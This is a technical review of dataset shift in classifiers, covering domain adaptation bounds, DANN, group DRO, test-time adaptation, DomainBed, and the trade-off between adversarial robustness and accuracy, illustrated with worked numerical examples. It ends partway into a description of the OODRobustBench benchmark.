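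Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019) derive a similar bound in *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation*. It replaces J with the average difference in P(y=1|x) between A and B, using either A's inputs or B's, whichever gives the smaller average. For hospital C this term is 4 points, because a hazy image is 40 points more likely to show pneumonia there and 10% of the images are hazy. The bound falls from 57% to 37%, but calculating it still requires labels from C.

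*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) proves that, without deployment labels, assuming covariate shift guarantees success only if the training and deployment inputs are also similar and a single classifier does well on both. The paper also describes pairs of tasks with the same training data and the same unlabelled deployment inputs, where importance weighting greatly helps on one task and badly hurts on the other.

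### Measuring shift when the inputs do not overlap

The average difference between the labelling rules of two domains is undefined if some inputs occur in only one domain. Chen and Xia (2026) address this problem in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*.

They use entropic optimal transport, which pairs training inputs with deployment inputs so that the average distance within pairs is small. A penalty on very concentrated pairings makes the solution unique. Covariate shift, S_X, is the minimum of this distance plus the penalty. Concept shift, S_Y, is the average difference between the label distributions of the paired inputs. Their bound is

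deployment loss ≤ training loss + a S_X + b S_Y,

where a measures how fast the loss can change with the input through the model's output, and b how fast it can change with the label.

This supplies the term missing from the bound in *TRACE*. For the classifier that labels every X-ray healthy, a = 0, so S_Y must account for the full 10.5-point rise in its error from hospital A to B. When the penalty is negligible, the pairing matches 30% of A's patients, who have clear images, with patients in B who have hazy ones. The pneumonia rate is 35 points higher for the hazy images, so S_Y is 0.3 × 0.35 = 0.105, which equals the rise in error.

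But P(y|x) is the same in both hospitals. Chen and Xia's concept shift can therefore be positive under pure covariate shift, and its value depends on how the modeller measures distance between inputs.

Their algorithm, DataShifts, estimates both quantities from labelled samples. Samples from the same distribution tend to look far apart in high dimensions, and the algorithm corrects for this. But it estimates S_Y by comparing single labels, which exaggerates the shift when labels are uncertain. For example, two patients with hazy images in hospital A have different diagnoses 48% of the time, so comparing two large samples from hospital A would give a concept shift of about 0.19 instead of zero.

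Chen and Xia tested the bound on enzyme measurements, coloured digits and PACS, an image benchmark with four visual styles. The bound followed the test error on all three, though only loosely on PACS. They attribute most of the failure on the enzyme data to concept shift between enzyme families. The method needs labels from deployment, so it can explain a loss of accuracy but cannot predict one before those labels are collected.

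### Features that hide where an input came from

If J is small, a modeller can lower the bound by reducing the training error and the difference in inputs together. Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015) turned this idea into an algorithm in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*. Their network, DANN, needs labelled training inputs and unlabelled deployment inputs. It has three parts, which learn together:

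- A feature extractor turns each input into a list of numbers.
- A label predictor classifies the labelled training inputs from those numbers.
- A domain classifier uses the same numbers to guess whether an input came from training or deployment.

Training adjusts the label predictor and the domain classifier to reduce their own errors. It adjusts the feature extractor to reduce the label predictor's errors and increase the domain classifier's. A "gradient reversal layer" makes this possible with ordinary training software. It passes the features to the domain classifier unchanged but multiplies the gradient that comes back by a negative number.

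Ganin and colleagues reported that their method outperformed earlier ones on product reviews and standard image benchmarks. The method implicitly assumes that J stays small for the new features, but changing the features can change J.

Zhao and colleagues show this with a one-dimensional example. Training inputs are uniform between −1 and 0, and the label is 1 above −½. Deployment inputs are uniform between 1 and 2, and the label is 1 below 1½. A rule that assigns label 1 between −½ and 1½ classifies both sets perfectly. Adding 1 to every training input and subtracting 1 from every deployment input makes both sets of features uniform between 0 and 1, so no domain classifier can separate them. But the labels are now opposite, so J rises from 0 to 1, and a classifier with no training errors is wrong on every deployment input.

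*Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) similarly argues that the usual bounds apply to fixed features and ignore information that the network discards while learning them. This loss of information may be worse for deployment inputs than for training inputs, and unlabelled data do not reveal it.

### Why matching features fails when class frequencies differ

In Zhao and colleagues' one-dimensional example, a different transformation could have matched the features without reversing the labels. But if the class frequencies differ, no transformation that matches the features can avoid errors.

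Suppose half the training photographs show cats and half show dogs, while 90% of the deployment photographs show cats. If the features have the same distribution in both sets, any classifier that uses them labels the same share of photographs, q, as cats in both. Its training error is at least |q − 0.5| and its deployment error at least |0.9 − q|, so the two errors add up to at least 40%. A classifier that makes no training errors has q = 0.5 and must mislabel at least 40% of the deployment photographs, whereas a classifier without this restriction on its features might have labelled every photograph correctly.

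Zhao and colleagues prove a general lower bound that also covers partly matched features:

R_A + R_B ≥ ½ (d_Y − d_Z)².

d_Y is the distance between the class frequencies in the two places, and d_Z is the distance between the feature distributions. Both are Jensen–Shannon distances, which run from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. The bound applies when d_Y is at least d_Z. For the cats and dogs, it guarantees only that the total error is at least 7.3%, which is weaker than the result of the direct count. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is not always the tightest possible.

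They also trained DANN to transfer between three digit datasets with different class frequencies. Accuracy on the new dataset rose for fewer than ten iterations and then gradually fell, while training accuracy kept rising. This fits the theory, although prolonged training could have lowered accuracy for other reasons too.

In *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*, Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues (2020) extend the lower bound to any number of classes and propose a fix. They estimate the new class frequencies from a confusion matrix, then weight the training examples by class before matching the features. In the example, weighting each cat by 1.8 and each dog by 0.2 makes the training data 90% cats, so matching no longer forces any errors. The fixed versions of DANN and two similar methods did better than the originals, especially when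 class frequencies differed greatly between the training and new data.

The repair relies on generalised label shift, which does not hold in the one-dimensional example. The two classes are equally common there, so every weight would be 1 and the labels would still be reversed.

### Why DANN did not help on satellite images

Cai and colleagues used their three-term decomposition to find out why DANN did no better than ordinary training on FMoW, the satellite images from different years. They applied it to the features in each network's last hidden layer instead of to the raw images. The table gives the accuracy lost in percentage points.

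| Source of the loss | Ordinary training | DANN |
|---|---|---|
| Features common to both periods | 2.8 | 0.3 |
| Change in labels for the same features | 0.0 | 5.3 |
| Features rare or absent in training | 4.6 | 1.5 |
| Total | 7.4 | 7.0 |

As intended, DANN removed most of the accuracy loss from changed features. But images with similar features now had different labels in the two periods, which reduced accuracy by almost as much. The standard errors are at most 0.4 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

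The split may still be somewhat inaccurate. DANN trains its features to be hard for a domain classifier to separate, and Cai and colleagues used logistic regression as their domain classifier. If logistic regression missed any remaining differences between the domains, the method would have counted their effect as a change in labels.

### Training for the worst case

Distributionally robust optimisation selects the classifier with the lowest worst-case error over a set of possible deployment distributions. It does not make the training and deployment data more alike.

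In the simplest version, the possible distributions are mixtures of known groups, such as hospitals or age bands. The algorithm, group DRO, repeats three steps:

1. Measure the current average loss in each group.
2. Multiply each group's weight by exp(η × its loss), where η is a small positive number, and rescale the weights to add up to 1.
3. Update the model to reduce the weighted loss.

Training gives more weight to groups with high losses until the model improves on them. If the deployment data mix these groups in any proportions, and the distribution within each group is unchanged, the overall error cannot exceed the error on the worst group. When the groups are the classes, this approach is the min-max criterion that Saerens and colleagues mention.

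Group DRO's protection can reduce accuracy. Suppose one rule has an error rate of 5% in a group that makes up 90% of the training data and 40% in the rest, while another has error rates of 10% and 20%. Ordinary training selects the first rule because its average error is lower, at 8.5% against 11%. Group DRO selects the second because its worst-group error is lower. The second rule is more accurate in deployment only if the smaller group grows from 10% to more than 20% of cases.

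Group DRO assumes that the modeller knows the relevant groups and that no new kind of case appears. Like importance weights, its group weights lose most of their influence in networks that fit every training example. Sagawa and colleagues, who introduced the method for neural networks in 2019, found that it helped only with strong regularisation or early stopping.

When the groups are unknown, the modeller can instead protect against every distribution within some distance of the training data. Cai and colleagues note that most such work allows the whole joint distribution to change, while some allows only P(x) or only P(y|x) to change.

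The worst-case error depends greatly on how groups can be defined. Suppose hospital A wants protection for any group that makes up at least 20% of its patients. If the group can depend on both image and diagnosis, the worst one has 200 members, including all 130 misclassified patients, so its error is 65%. If the group can depend only on the image, the worst one is the patients with hazy images, and its error is 40%.

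For worst-case accuracy, the joint version cannot improve on minimising the ordinary error. The worst-case error is always the ordinary error divided by 0.2, capped at 100%, so the classifier with the lowest ordinary error also has the lowest worst-case error. Training can still give a different classifier, because it minimises a smooth loss instead of counting errors, but that classifier has no better worst-case guarantee for accuracy.

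### Adapting while the model is in use

Test-time adaptation changes a trained model as unlabelled deployment inputs arrive, without going back to the training data. One common method uses batch normalisation, which replaces a signal z inside the network with (z − m)/s, where m is the signal's mean and s its standard deviation. A deployed network normally uses the m and s stored during training. The adaptive version recalculates them from each batch of deployment inputs.

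If a new camera turns every signal z into cz + d, with c positive, the recalculated mean is cm + d and the standard deviation is cs. The normalised signal is then

(cz + d − cm − d) / cs = (z − m)/s,

exactly as before. Recalculation therefore removes a uniform change in scale or offset, provided the mix of classes is also the same as before.

Recalculating the mean on new data can damage a classifier that was working well if the class frequencies have changed. Suppose a signal averages 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 0.5 within each class. With equal numbers of each, the mean is 0, and a boundary there is right 97.7% of the time. If 90% of the animals in a new batch are cats, and each class looks as it did in training, the mean rises to 0.8 and recalculation moves the boundary with it. The classifier then labels only 66% of the cats correctly, and overall accuracy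 falls to 69%. In a batch of cats alone, it would label half of them dogs. As with DANN, forcing the new features to match the training features turns a harmless change in class frequencies into errors.

Another method, Tent, dates from 2020 and also reduces the entropy of the predictions:

H = −Σ p(y|x) log p(y|x).

Entropy is zero when the model gives one label a probability of 1, and highest when all labels are equally likely. For each batch, Tent recalculates the means and standard deviations, then adjusts the scales and offsets that follow each normalisation to lower the average entropy. The method assumes that the model's most probable label is usually right and that only its probability is too low.

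That assumption fails when inputs are ambiguous. Hospital A's score of 0.40 for hazy images is correct, but lowering the entropy would push it towards zero. The predicted label would not change, but the hospital could no longer use the scores to estimate its accuracy or pneumonia rate. Entropy is also zero if the model gives every input the same label with certainty, so repeated updates can end in that state. A long run of one class makes this more likely, because each update can make the model more inclined to predict that class.

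Niu and colleagues reported in 2023 that test-time adaptation methods can fail to improve accuracy, or can reduce it, when classes arrive unevenly, batches are small or several types of shift are mixed. They attributed much of this to batch normalisation. Networks that normalise each input separately were more stable, though entropy minimisation could still make them predict the same label for every input. An operator who expects classes to arrive unevenly can keep the original model running alongside the adapted one and compare the two on a few labelled cases.

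### Comparisons with ordinary training

Many papers have reported that a specialised method beats ordinary training, which minimises the average training loss. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) checked such claims with a new benchmark, DomainBed, in which models are trained on several sources, such as photographs and cartoons, and tested on a new one. Unlike DANN's original setting, DomainBed provides no unlabelled inputs from the new source, so DANN and similar methods match the training sources to one another.

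They tested ordinary training and eight popular alternatives on seven image data sets, with the same networks and the same tuning procedure. Ordinary training did as well as the alternatives and better than any result previously published for them. Its own score depended considerably on how the experimenters chose settings such as the learning rate:

| Data used to choose the settings | Average accuracy | Accuracy on ColoredMNIST |
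|---|---|---|
| Held-back cases from the training sources | 67.0% | 52.0% |
| Each training source held out in turn | 63.8% | 34.2% |
| Labelled cases from the test source | 68.9% | 58.5% |

ColoredMNIST has only two labels, so 34.2% is worse than guessing. The link between colour and label varies between its sources, and settings that work for one held-out source can fail on another. This data set alone accounts for about 2.5 of the 3.2 points between the first two averages. The rule in the last row requires labels that a modeller facing an unknown source would not have, so a paper that uses this rule for its own method and a different one for ordinary training can report a gain that comes from tuning. *SAND-mask* (2021), which proposes a newer method, reports 66.6% and 68.7% for ordinary training under the first and last rules, so gaps of a few tenths of a point between methods mean little.

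An average over seven data sets can also hide real gains on one of them. Chen and Xia found that CORAL and MMD, which match features across sources, had lower errors on ColoredMNIST than ordinary training did, so a method that is a poor default can still work where its assumption holds.

The tabular study by Wang, Liu and colleagues still supported the general finding in August 2025, and Chen and Xia still cite DomainBed in 2026 as a result that theory needs to explain.

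Broad pretraining is an alternative that requires no guess about the type of shift. A network pretrained on images from many cameras, styles and viewpoints should receive fewer unfamiliar inputs in deployment. The evidence in its favour is better but uneven, as the contrast between wildlife and satellite images showed. Recent methods such as *Proposal2Adapter* build on pretraining. But pretraining mainly reduces the errors that come from fitting the new inputs badly. It could not have helped the income classifier identify who in Puerto Rico spoke English, because the inputs lacked that information.

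### Combining old data with a few new labels

When some deployment labels are available, Ben-David and colleagues recommend training on both sets and choosing how much each one counts:

minimise α × (error on deployment cases) + (1 − α) × (error on training cases).

The weight α ranges from 0, which ignores the new labels, to 1, which ignores the old ones. The gap between this combined error and the true deployment error is at most (1 − α)(D + J), apart from sampling noise. A larger α therefore reduces the harm from the shift but makes the result depend more on the small sample of new labels. In experiments on product reviews, intermediate values of α worked better than using either set alone or weighting every case equally.

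Pooling the cases can give the new ones too little influence. If hospital C adds 100 patients to 1,000 from hospital A, pooling sets α, the weight on the new cases, to 9%. On average, calling hazy images healthy then still fits the combined data better, although it is wrong in hospital C. The correct rule for hospital C fits better only when α exceeds 40%.

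## Adversarial perturbations as a shift, and what training against them does to clean accuracy

Moreno-Torres and colleagues write that an adversary who works around a classifier can introduce "any possible kind of dataset shift". This is true of an adversary without limits. For example, a spammer can send more spam, which changes P(y), or write a new kind of message, which changes P(x|y).

Most research on adversarial perturbations studies a much weaker attacker, whose change d to each input stays within a limit ε small enough that the correct label doesn't change.

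### The category of a small perturbation

Every case keeps its label, so P(y) cannot change, but P(x|y) does. In a Y→X problem, the attack is therefore concept shift.

In an X→Y problem, the type of shift an attack causes depends on whether the classes overlap. Suppose two equally common Gaussian classes have means −1.5 and 1.5 and variance 0.5, as in the 2012 examples, and an attacker moves every input 0.5 towards the other class. The means become −1 and 1, and the log-odds of class 1 change from 6x to 4x. Both P(x) and P(y|x) change, so this is one of the "other shifts". Accuracy falls from 98.3% to 92.1%, although the old boundary at 0 is still the best one. If the classes were so far apart that no perturbed input could belong to another class, one fixed rule would label all inputs correctly, and the attack would be covariate shift.

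Adversarial perturbations differ from natural shifts in two ways that matter more than which category of shift they belong to. First, they depend on the model. Hospital B has the same patients whichever classifier it installs, but an attacker calculates the perturbation d from the classifier itself, so replacing the classifier changes the deployment distribution.

Second, a perturbation can move inputs to where the training density is nearly zero. Suppose the images of one class have 10,000 independent features, each Gaussian with variance 1, and the attack moves every feature by 0.05, a twentieth of a standard deviation. Nobody would notice the change, but the effective fraction of the training sample after importance weighting is exp(−10,000 × 0.05²), or exp(−25), which is about one in 70 billion, so no real training set is large enough for weighting to work.

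### Training on worst-case inputs

Adversarial training, the standard defence, creates the missing inputs. It looks for the model parameters θ that solve

min_θ E[ max_{‖d‖ ≤ ε} L(x + d, y; θ) ],

where L is the loss. The inner maximum is the attacker's best move and the outer minimum is the modeller's reply. In practice, training repeats three steps:

1. Take a batch of labelled training inputs.
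2. Change each input in several small steps that increase the current model's loss, keeping the total change within ε.
3. Update θ to reduce the loss on the changed inputs.

Adversarial training recomputes the perturbations as the model changes, so it accounts for the attacker's dependence on the model. With three attack steps per batch, it takes about four times as much computation as ordinary training.

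### Losing clean accuracy without any shift

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a simple distribution on which a model that withstands adversarial perturbations must be less accurate on ordinary inputs than the best model that need not withstand them.

The labels −1 and 1 are equally common. One strong feature equals the label 95% of the time. There are also d weak features, each Gaussian with variance 1 and a mean of η times the label. If d is 10,000 and η is 0.03, the sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51.2% of the time, but the sign of the average of all d matches it 99.9% of the time.

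An attacker who can change each feature by up to 0.06 can move the mean of every weak feature from 0.03 to −0.03 when the label is 1, and from −0.03 to 0.03 when the label is −1. The strong feature is always 1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 hardly affects it.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the weak features | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| Strong feature only | 95% | 95% |

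No other classifier can combine the best clean accuracy with the best robust accuracy. The strong feature is wrong in 5% of cases, which are the exceptions here. After the attack, a normal case with label 1 has a strong feature of 1 and weak features that point to −1, so it looks exactly like an exception with label −1. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can be wrong on at most a fifth of the exceptions, so it can be right on at most a fifth of the attacked normal cases. Tsipras and colleagues prove that such a classifier has a robust accuracy of at most 19%. For a classifier with 96% clean accuracy, the limit is 76%.

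Importance weighting would fail here for another reason. The attacked inputs do resemble some training inputs, but those have the opposite label.

For a standard type of linear classifier, Tsipras and colleagues also prove that ordinary training gives over 99% clean accuracy and under 1% robust accuracy, while adversarial training gives 95% for both. Adversarial training thus lowers clean accuracy by at least four points here, even with unlimited data and no dataset shift.

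Adversarial training raised clean accuracy when networks had few training examples, especially on handwritten digits, because the perturbed inputs worked like extra training data. On the full data sets, it lowered clean accuracy.

### Is the cost unavoidable?

It is unclear how well this distribution represents real images. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) points out that researchers have never precisely defined "robust" and "non-robust" features, but it describes evidence that fragile but useful features exist. A network trained on images adversarially perturbed towards another class, and labelled as that class, still had some success on ordinary test images. It could only have learned this from the perturbations. *Decoder-free Robustness Disentanglement without (Additional) Supervision* (2020) objects that the model of Tsipras and colleagues makes non-robust features look sufficient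 for the best accuracy. In its own version of the model, neither kind of feature is perfect, and the most accurate classifier uses both.

A more basic objection is that the classes overlap in the model but hardly do in image collections. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the distance from each test image to the nearest training image of another class, as the largest difference in any pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. In CIFAR-10 the smallest distance was 0.220, compared with the usual ε of 0.031. In SVHN, a collection of house numbers, it was 0.110 with the same ε.

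If every two classes are at least 2r apart, a perfect classifier exists for perturbations smaller than r. It assigns each input to the class with the nearest possible member. A perturbed input is less than r from its own class and more than r from every other class, so the classifier labels it correctly. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off comes from current training methods. The robust networks they tested did much better on training images than on test images, and adding dropout to two of the methods improved both clean and robust accuracy.

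But the perfect classifier requires knowing every image that could belong to each class, and a training set contains only a sample. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) describes a family of distributions where a perfectly robust classifier always exists and a simple algorithm reaches perfect clean accuracy. It argues that learning the robust classifier can still take far more data. *Fundamental Tradeoffs in Distributionally Adversarial Training* (2021) cites an argument that extra unlabelled data can ease the conflict between robustness and clean accuracy.

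Even where classes overlap, the loss of clean accuracy can be small in theory. Mousavi Hosseini, Abouei and Rohban (2021), in *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification*, compare the Bayes-optimal classifier with the most robust one in a Gaussian model. In the worst case, the gap in clean accuracy between them grows in proportion to ε², so halving a small ε would cut it to a quarter. Under certain conditions, the gap is smallest when the classes are equally common. In the one-dimensional example above, equally common classes bring the gap to zero. If class 1 made up 80% of cases, training against ε = 0.5 would move the best boundary from −0.23 to −0.35 and lower clean accuracy by less than 0.1 points.

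### The cost in trained networks

Real networks lose much more. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) lists the clean ImageNet accuracy of publicly available networks trained against perturbations with different limits ε on the change to any pixel. A change of 1/255 is one step of brightness in an ordinary image file.

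| Limit in training | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | Wide ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 69.8% | 75.8% | 77.0% |
| 0.5/255 | 66.1% | 73.7% | 75.8% |
| 1/255 | 63.5% | 72.1% | 74.7% |
| 2/255 | 59.6% | 69.1% | 72.4% |
| 4/255 | 52.5% | 63.9% | 68.4% |
| 8/255 | 42.1% | 54.5% | 60.8% |

Larger networks lose less clean accuracy to adversarial training. For ResNet-50, each doubling of the perturbation limit ε multiplies this loss by about 1.8, whereas the Gaussian model predicts a factor of four for small ε. The loss therefore shrinks more slowly than the model predicts as ε decreases.

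Newer adversarially trained networks have higher clean accuracy. In *EasyRobust*, a toolkit for training and testing robust image models, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025) report 75.1% clean accuracy and 47.4% robust accuracy at ε = 4/255 for their best such network, a Swin-B. Its clean accuracy is close to that of an ordinary ResNet-50 but still about eight points below that of an ordinary Swin-B, which reaches about 83.5%. *VanillaBench* (2026), which compares robust models with ordinary ones, finds that the most recent robust models are closer to ordinary accuracy than early ones were. The gap remains substantial, especially on harder data sets such as CIFAR-100.

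### Noise, blur, fog and contrast

An adversarially trained model has lower clean accuracy than an ordinary model at first, but it could still be more accurate when the data shift. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, tested this on CIFAR-10 images with 15 artificial corruptions. They also tested AutoAugment, which trains on a varied mixture of ordinary image transformations, after removing its brightness and contrast changes because the test included those. All the figures below are clean accuracies, since the corruptions were not chosen to fool a particular model.

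| Test images | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrupted | 96.3% | 87.3% | 96.9% |
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 82.8% | 78.3% |
| Glass blur | 56.8% | 80.2% | 76.2% |
| Pixelation | 73.2% | 85.3% | 70.7% |
| Brightness | 94.9% | 87.1% | 96.4% |
| Contrast | 82.3% | 77.0% | 95.3% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 72.6% | 94.6% |
| Average of all 15 corruptions | 77.3% | 81.0% | 86.1% |

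Adversarial training raised accuracy by 15 points on shot noise and lowered it by 17 on fog. Its average accuracy was higher than that of ordinary training, but its mean corruption error was worse. This measure divides the model's error on each corruption by the ordinary model's error and averages the ratios, with the ordinary model at 100. Adversarial training scored 108 because it made more than twice as many errors as the ordinary model on brightness and fog, where the ordinary model made few. AutoAugment scored 64 and did not reduce accuracy on uncorrupted images.

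Yin and colleagues explain the pattern by spatial frequency. Noise mainly affects fine detail, which is high-frequency, while fog and low contrast mainly affect broad areas of light and dark, which are low-frequency. Adversarial training makes a network rely less on fine detail. When they added noise only at the lowest frequencies, the ordinary network made less than half as many errors as the adversarially trained one, but the adversarially trained network did far better with high-frequency noise.

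This also helps explain the loss on uncorrupted images. Networks trained and tested on ImageNet pictures containing only fine detail that is nearly invisible to people were over 50% accurate. A network that ignores this detail loses useful information, much as it would by ignoring the weak features in the model of Tsipras and colleagues. *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021) also finds that removing high-frequency features considerably lowers accuracy on clean images.

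The explanation works less well for low frequencies. Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same frequencies as fog, and its accuracy on the heaviest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. They suggest that a network can learn to ignore high frequencies more easily than low ones, because natural images contain mostly low frequencies.

### New photographs and new microphones

The gains are small or absent on natural image shifts. Mao and colleagues list results for AdvProp, which trains on both clean and perturbed images but normalises them separately to protect clean accuracy. The table compares its original ResNet-50 with one trained by AugMix, which uses random image transformations and no adversary.

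| Test images | AdvProp | AugMix |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 77.0% | 77.5% |
| ImageNet-V2 | 65.3% | 65.4% |
| ObjectNet (household objects in unusual positions) | 18.2% | 17.5% |
| Sketches | 26.0% | 28.5% |

Moayeri and colleagues divided each network's accuracy on shifted images by its ImageNet accuracy. For ObjectNet, where backgrounds and viewpoints are unfamiliar, this ratio was lower with standard adversarial training than without it. For artificial corruptions, it was about the same.

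They take this as evidence of harm beyond the loss of clean accuracy, but the ratio would probably fall anyway as clean accuracy fell. In Recht and colleagues' ImageNet-V2 results, the best model kept 87% of its original accuracy, but on the trend they found, an ordinary model that started at 63.9% would keep only 80% of its accuracy. A fairer comparison would use ordinary and adversarially trained networks with the same clean accuracy.

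Results are more positive for sound recordings. Heinrich, Rauch and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification*, trained networks on recordings that focus on a single bird, then tested them on recordings from microphones left running outdoors. The test recordings differ in microphone and background noise, and several species may call at once. Heinrich and colleagues describe this mainly as covariate shift, although the mix of labels also changes.

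They measured performance by mean average precision, which is higher when a model scores recordings that contain a species above those that don't, and which weights all species equally. On unperturbed test recordings, adversarial training raised mean average precision by up to 10.5% in relative terms, so 0.40 would become about 0.44. A variant that perturbs recordings to change the network's internal features, instead of increasing its loss, raised it by up to 7.9%.

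The method also perturbed the network's weights during training, so changes to the inputs may not account for the whole gain. The result is still compatible with the image experiments. Background noise may resemble the corruptions that adversarial training helps with, and perturbed recordings may add variety that the training set lacks. Heinrich and colleagues did not test these explanations separately.

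### Greater reliance on backgrounds

Adversarial training can also make a model rely more on spurious features, such as the water behind seabirds, which predict the label in training but do not determine it.

Moayeri and colleagues explain why with a linear model that predicts a number y as θ·x. For squared error, the attacker's best move has an exact solution:

max_{‖d‖_p ≤ ε} (y − θ·(x + d))² = (|y − θ·x| + ε‖θ‖_q)², with 1/p + 1/q = 1.

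The attack adds ε‖θ‖_q to the size of every error, so adversarial training favours weights with a small q-norm. Suppose a spurious feature is almost a copy of the core feature that determines y. Putting a weight of 1 on the core feature then gives nearly the same predictions as putting ½ on each. The table shows how much the attack adds to the error.

| What the attack limits | Core feature only | Weight split equally |
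|---|---|---|
| Sum of the changes (ℓ1) | ε | 0.5ε |
| Euclidean length of the change (ℓ2) | ε | 0.71ε |
| Largest single change (ℓ∞) | ε | ε |

Under the first two limits, splitting the weight makes the attacker spread a fixed budget over more features. Under ℓ∞, the attacker can change every feature by the full ε, so splitting doesn't help. But if the spurious feature had values three times as large, a weight of ⅓ on it alone would give nearly the same predictions, and the attack would shift the prediction by only ε/3. Under ℓ∞, adversarial training therefore increases reliance on spurious features only when they have a larger scale than the core features.

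Moayeri and colleagues tested this on ImageNet-9, a dataset of objects pasted onto new backgrounds. Replacing backgrounds from the same class with random ones lowered the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50 by 9.7% in relative terms, and that of a ResNet-50 trained against large ℓ2 perturbations by 18.9%. The absolute drop was larger than for ordinary networks in nine of ten ℓ2-trained networks and five of ten ℓ∞-trained networks.

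They found a similar pattern on Waterbirds, where 95% of training images show land birds on land or water birds on water. They trained only a new last layer on each network's fixed features. All ten ℓ2-trained networks and six of the ten ℓ∞-trained ones lost more accuracy on mismatched backgrounds than the ordinary networks did.

The linear theory assumes that core and spurious features are separate parts of the input, so it does not cover cases such as an object's colour. It also does not explain why some ℓ∞-trained networks relied on backgrounds less than ordinary ones did.

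### When perturbations reduce that reliance

*On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) studies when this happens. Its model has a label of −1 or 1 and two Gaussian features. The core feature has a mean of μ₁ times the label. The spurious feature has a mean of μ₂ times the label in a fraction ζ of cases and −μ₂ times the label in the rest. A feature's separability, m, measures how easily its two clusters can be told apart, and equals μ² when the variance is 1.

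Full adversarial training is hard to analyse because the perturbations keep changing, so they use a simpler procedure:

1. Train a linear classifier on clean data.
2. Perturb all the training data to fool that classifier.
3. Train a second classifier on the perturbed data.
4. Compare the two on clean test data where the spurious feature is right only half the time.

When the spurious correlation is moderate, ℓ∞ perturbations can improve accuracy on the shifted data over a wide range of separabilities. When the correlation is strong, they can still improve it if the core feature is easier to separate than the spurious one (m₁ > m₂). If the spurious feature is easier to separate, both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ perturbations can lower accuracy under a strong correlation.

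A simplified calculation shows why. When the label is 1, the core feature averages μ₁ and the spurious one averages (2ζ − 1)μ₂. An ℓ∞ attack subtracts ε from both, so the feature with the smaller average loses a larger share of it. In a classifier fitted by least squares, reliance on the spurious feature relative to the core one is proportional to the ratio of these averages. The table shows the ratio for an attack with ε = 0.5.

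| μ₁ (core) | μ₂ (spurious) | ζ | Spurious/core ratio before | Ratio after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 70% | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 2 | 95% | 1.80 | 2.60 |
| 2 | 1 | 95% | 0.45 | 0.27 |

An ℓ2 attack instead changes each feature in proportion to its weight. The spurious feature has a small weight relative to its mean, because it points the wrong way in some cases and so varies more within each class. The attack therefore removes a smaller share of the spurious feature's mean than of the core feature's, and adversarial training makes the model rely more on the spurious feature.

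Wang and colleagues found the same pattern in experiments on artificial data, both with their two-stage procedure and with standard adversarial training. They did not test real images, where separability is hard to measure. The theory may explain why Moayeri and colleagues got mixed results with ℓ∞ training, but nobody can yet use it to predict whether adversarial training will help on a particular set of photographs.

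## What dataset shift does to adversarial robustness

Developers usually measure robust accuracy on test inputs from the training distribution. But a hospital that installs a robust classifier needs to know whether the classifier will also withstand perturbations of the hospital's own X-rays, which come from different patients and scanners.

### How a shift changes robust accuracy

An input is stable if no change within the limit ε alters the classifier's label for it. An attacker can make the classifier mislabel any unstable input, whatever the correct label is. Robust accuracy is therefore the share of inputs that are stable and that the classifier labels correctly.

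Stability depends only on the classifier and the input. Under covariate shift, the chance e_ε(x) that an attack at x succeeds therefore stays fixed, and the formula for clean error carries over:

change in robust error = ∫ [p_B(x) − p_A(x)] e_ε(x) dx.

Robust accuracy can fall much further than clean accuracy when new inputs land within ε of the decision boundary, because e_ε(x) is 1 everywhere in that region. In the corrected 2012 example of covariate shift, where one of the two Gaussians moves from 1.5 to 0.5, clean accuracy falls from 98.3% to 94.3%. With ε = 0.5, robust accuracy falls from 92.1% to about 74.7%.

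Under prior probability shift, the robust recall of each class stays fixed, and robust accuracy is the average of these recalls weighted by class frequency. The screening test from earlier has recalls of 99% on healthy people and 80% on sick people. Suppose its robust recalls are 95% and 40%. When the share of sick people rises from 5% to 50%, clean accuracy falls by 8.6 points and robust accuracy by 24.8.

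A shift can reduce robust accuracy without affecting clean accuracy. For example, if two equally common Gaussian classes have means of ±1.5 and variance 0.5, a boundary at 0 has a clean accuracy of 98.3%, and halving every input, as a loss of contrast would, doesn't change that. But the classes are now half as far apart, while the attacker can still move each input by up to 0.5, so robust accuracy falls from 92.1% to 76.0%. Retraining would not help because the boundary is already the best one.

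*On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (2019) describes a related effect in image datasets. Its experiments created versions of each dataset with a different P(x) but roughly the same P(y|x). Models trained normally had similar clean accuracy on every version, but the robust accuracy of adversarially trained models varied. The researchers trained new models on each version, so the result concerns how hard robustness is to achieve on a given distribution and does not show what happens to a model already in use.

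### The design of OODRobustBench

*OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) is the largest test of models already trained. The version published in 2024 covers 706 models. Of these, 635 are CIFAR-10 models and 56 are ImageNet models, all adversarially trained against perturbations of limited size. The other 15 use different defences, and five of them were trained to cope with corrupted images. The team took 187 models from earlier work and trained the rest.

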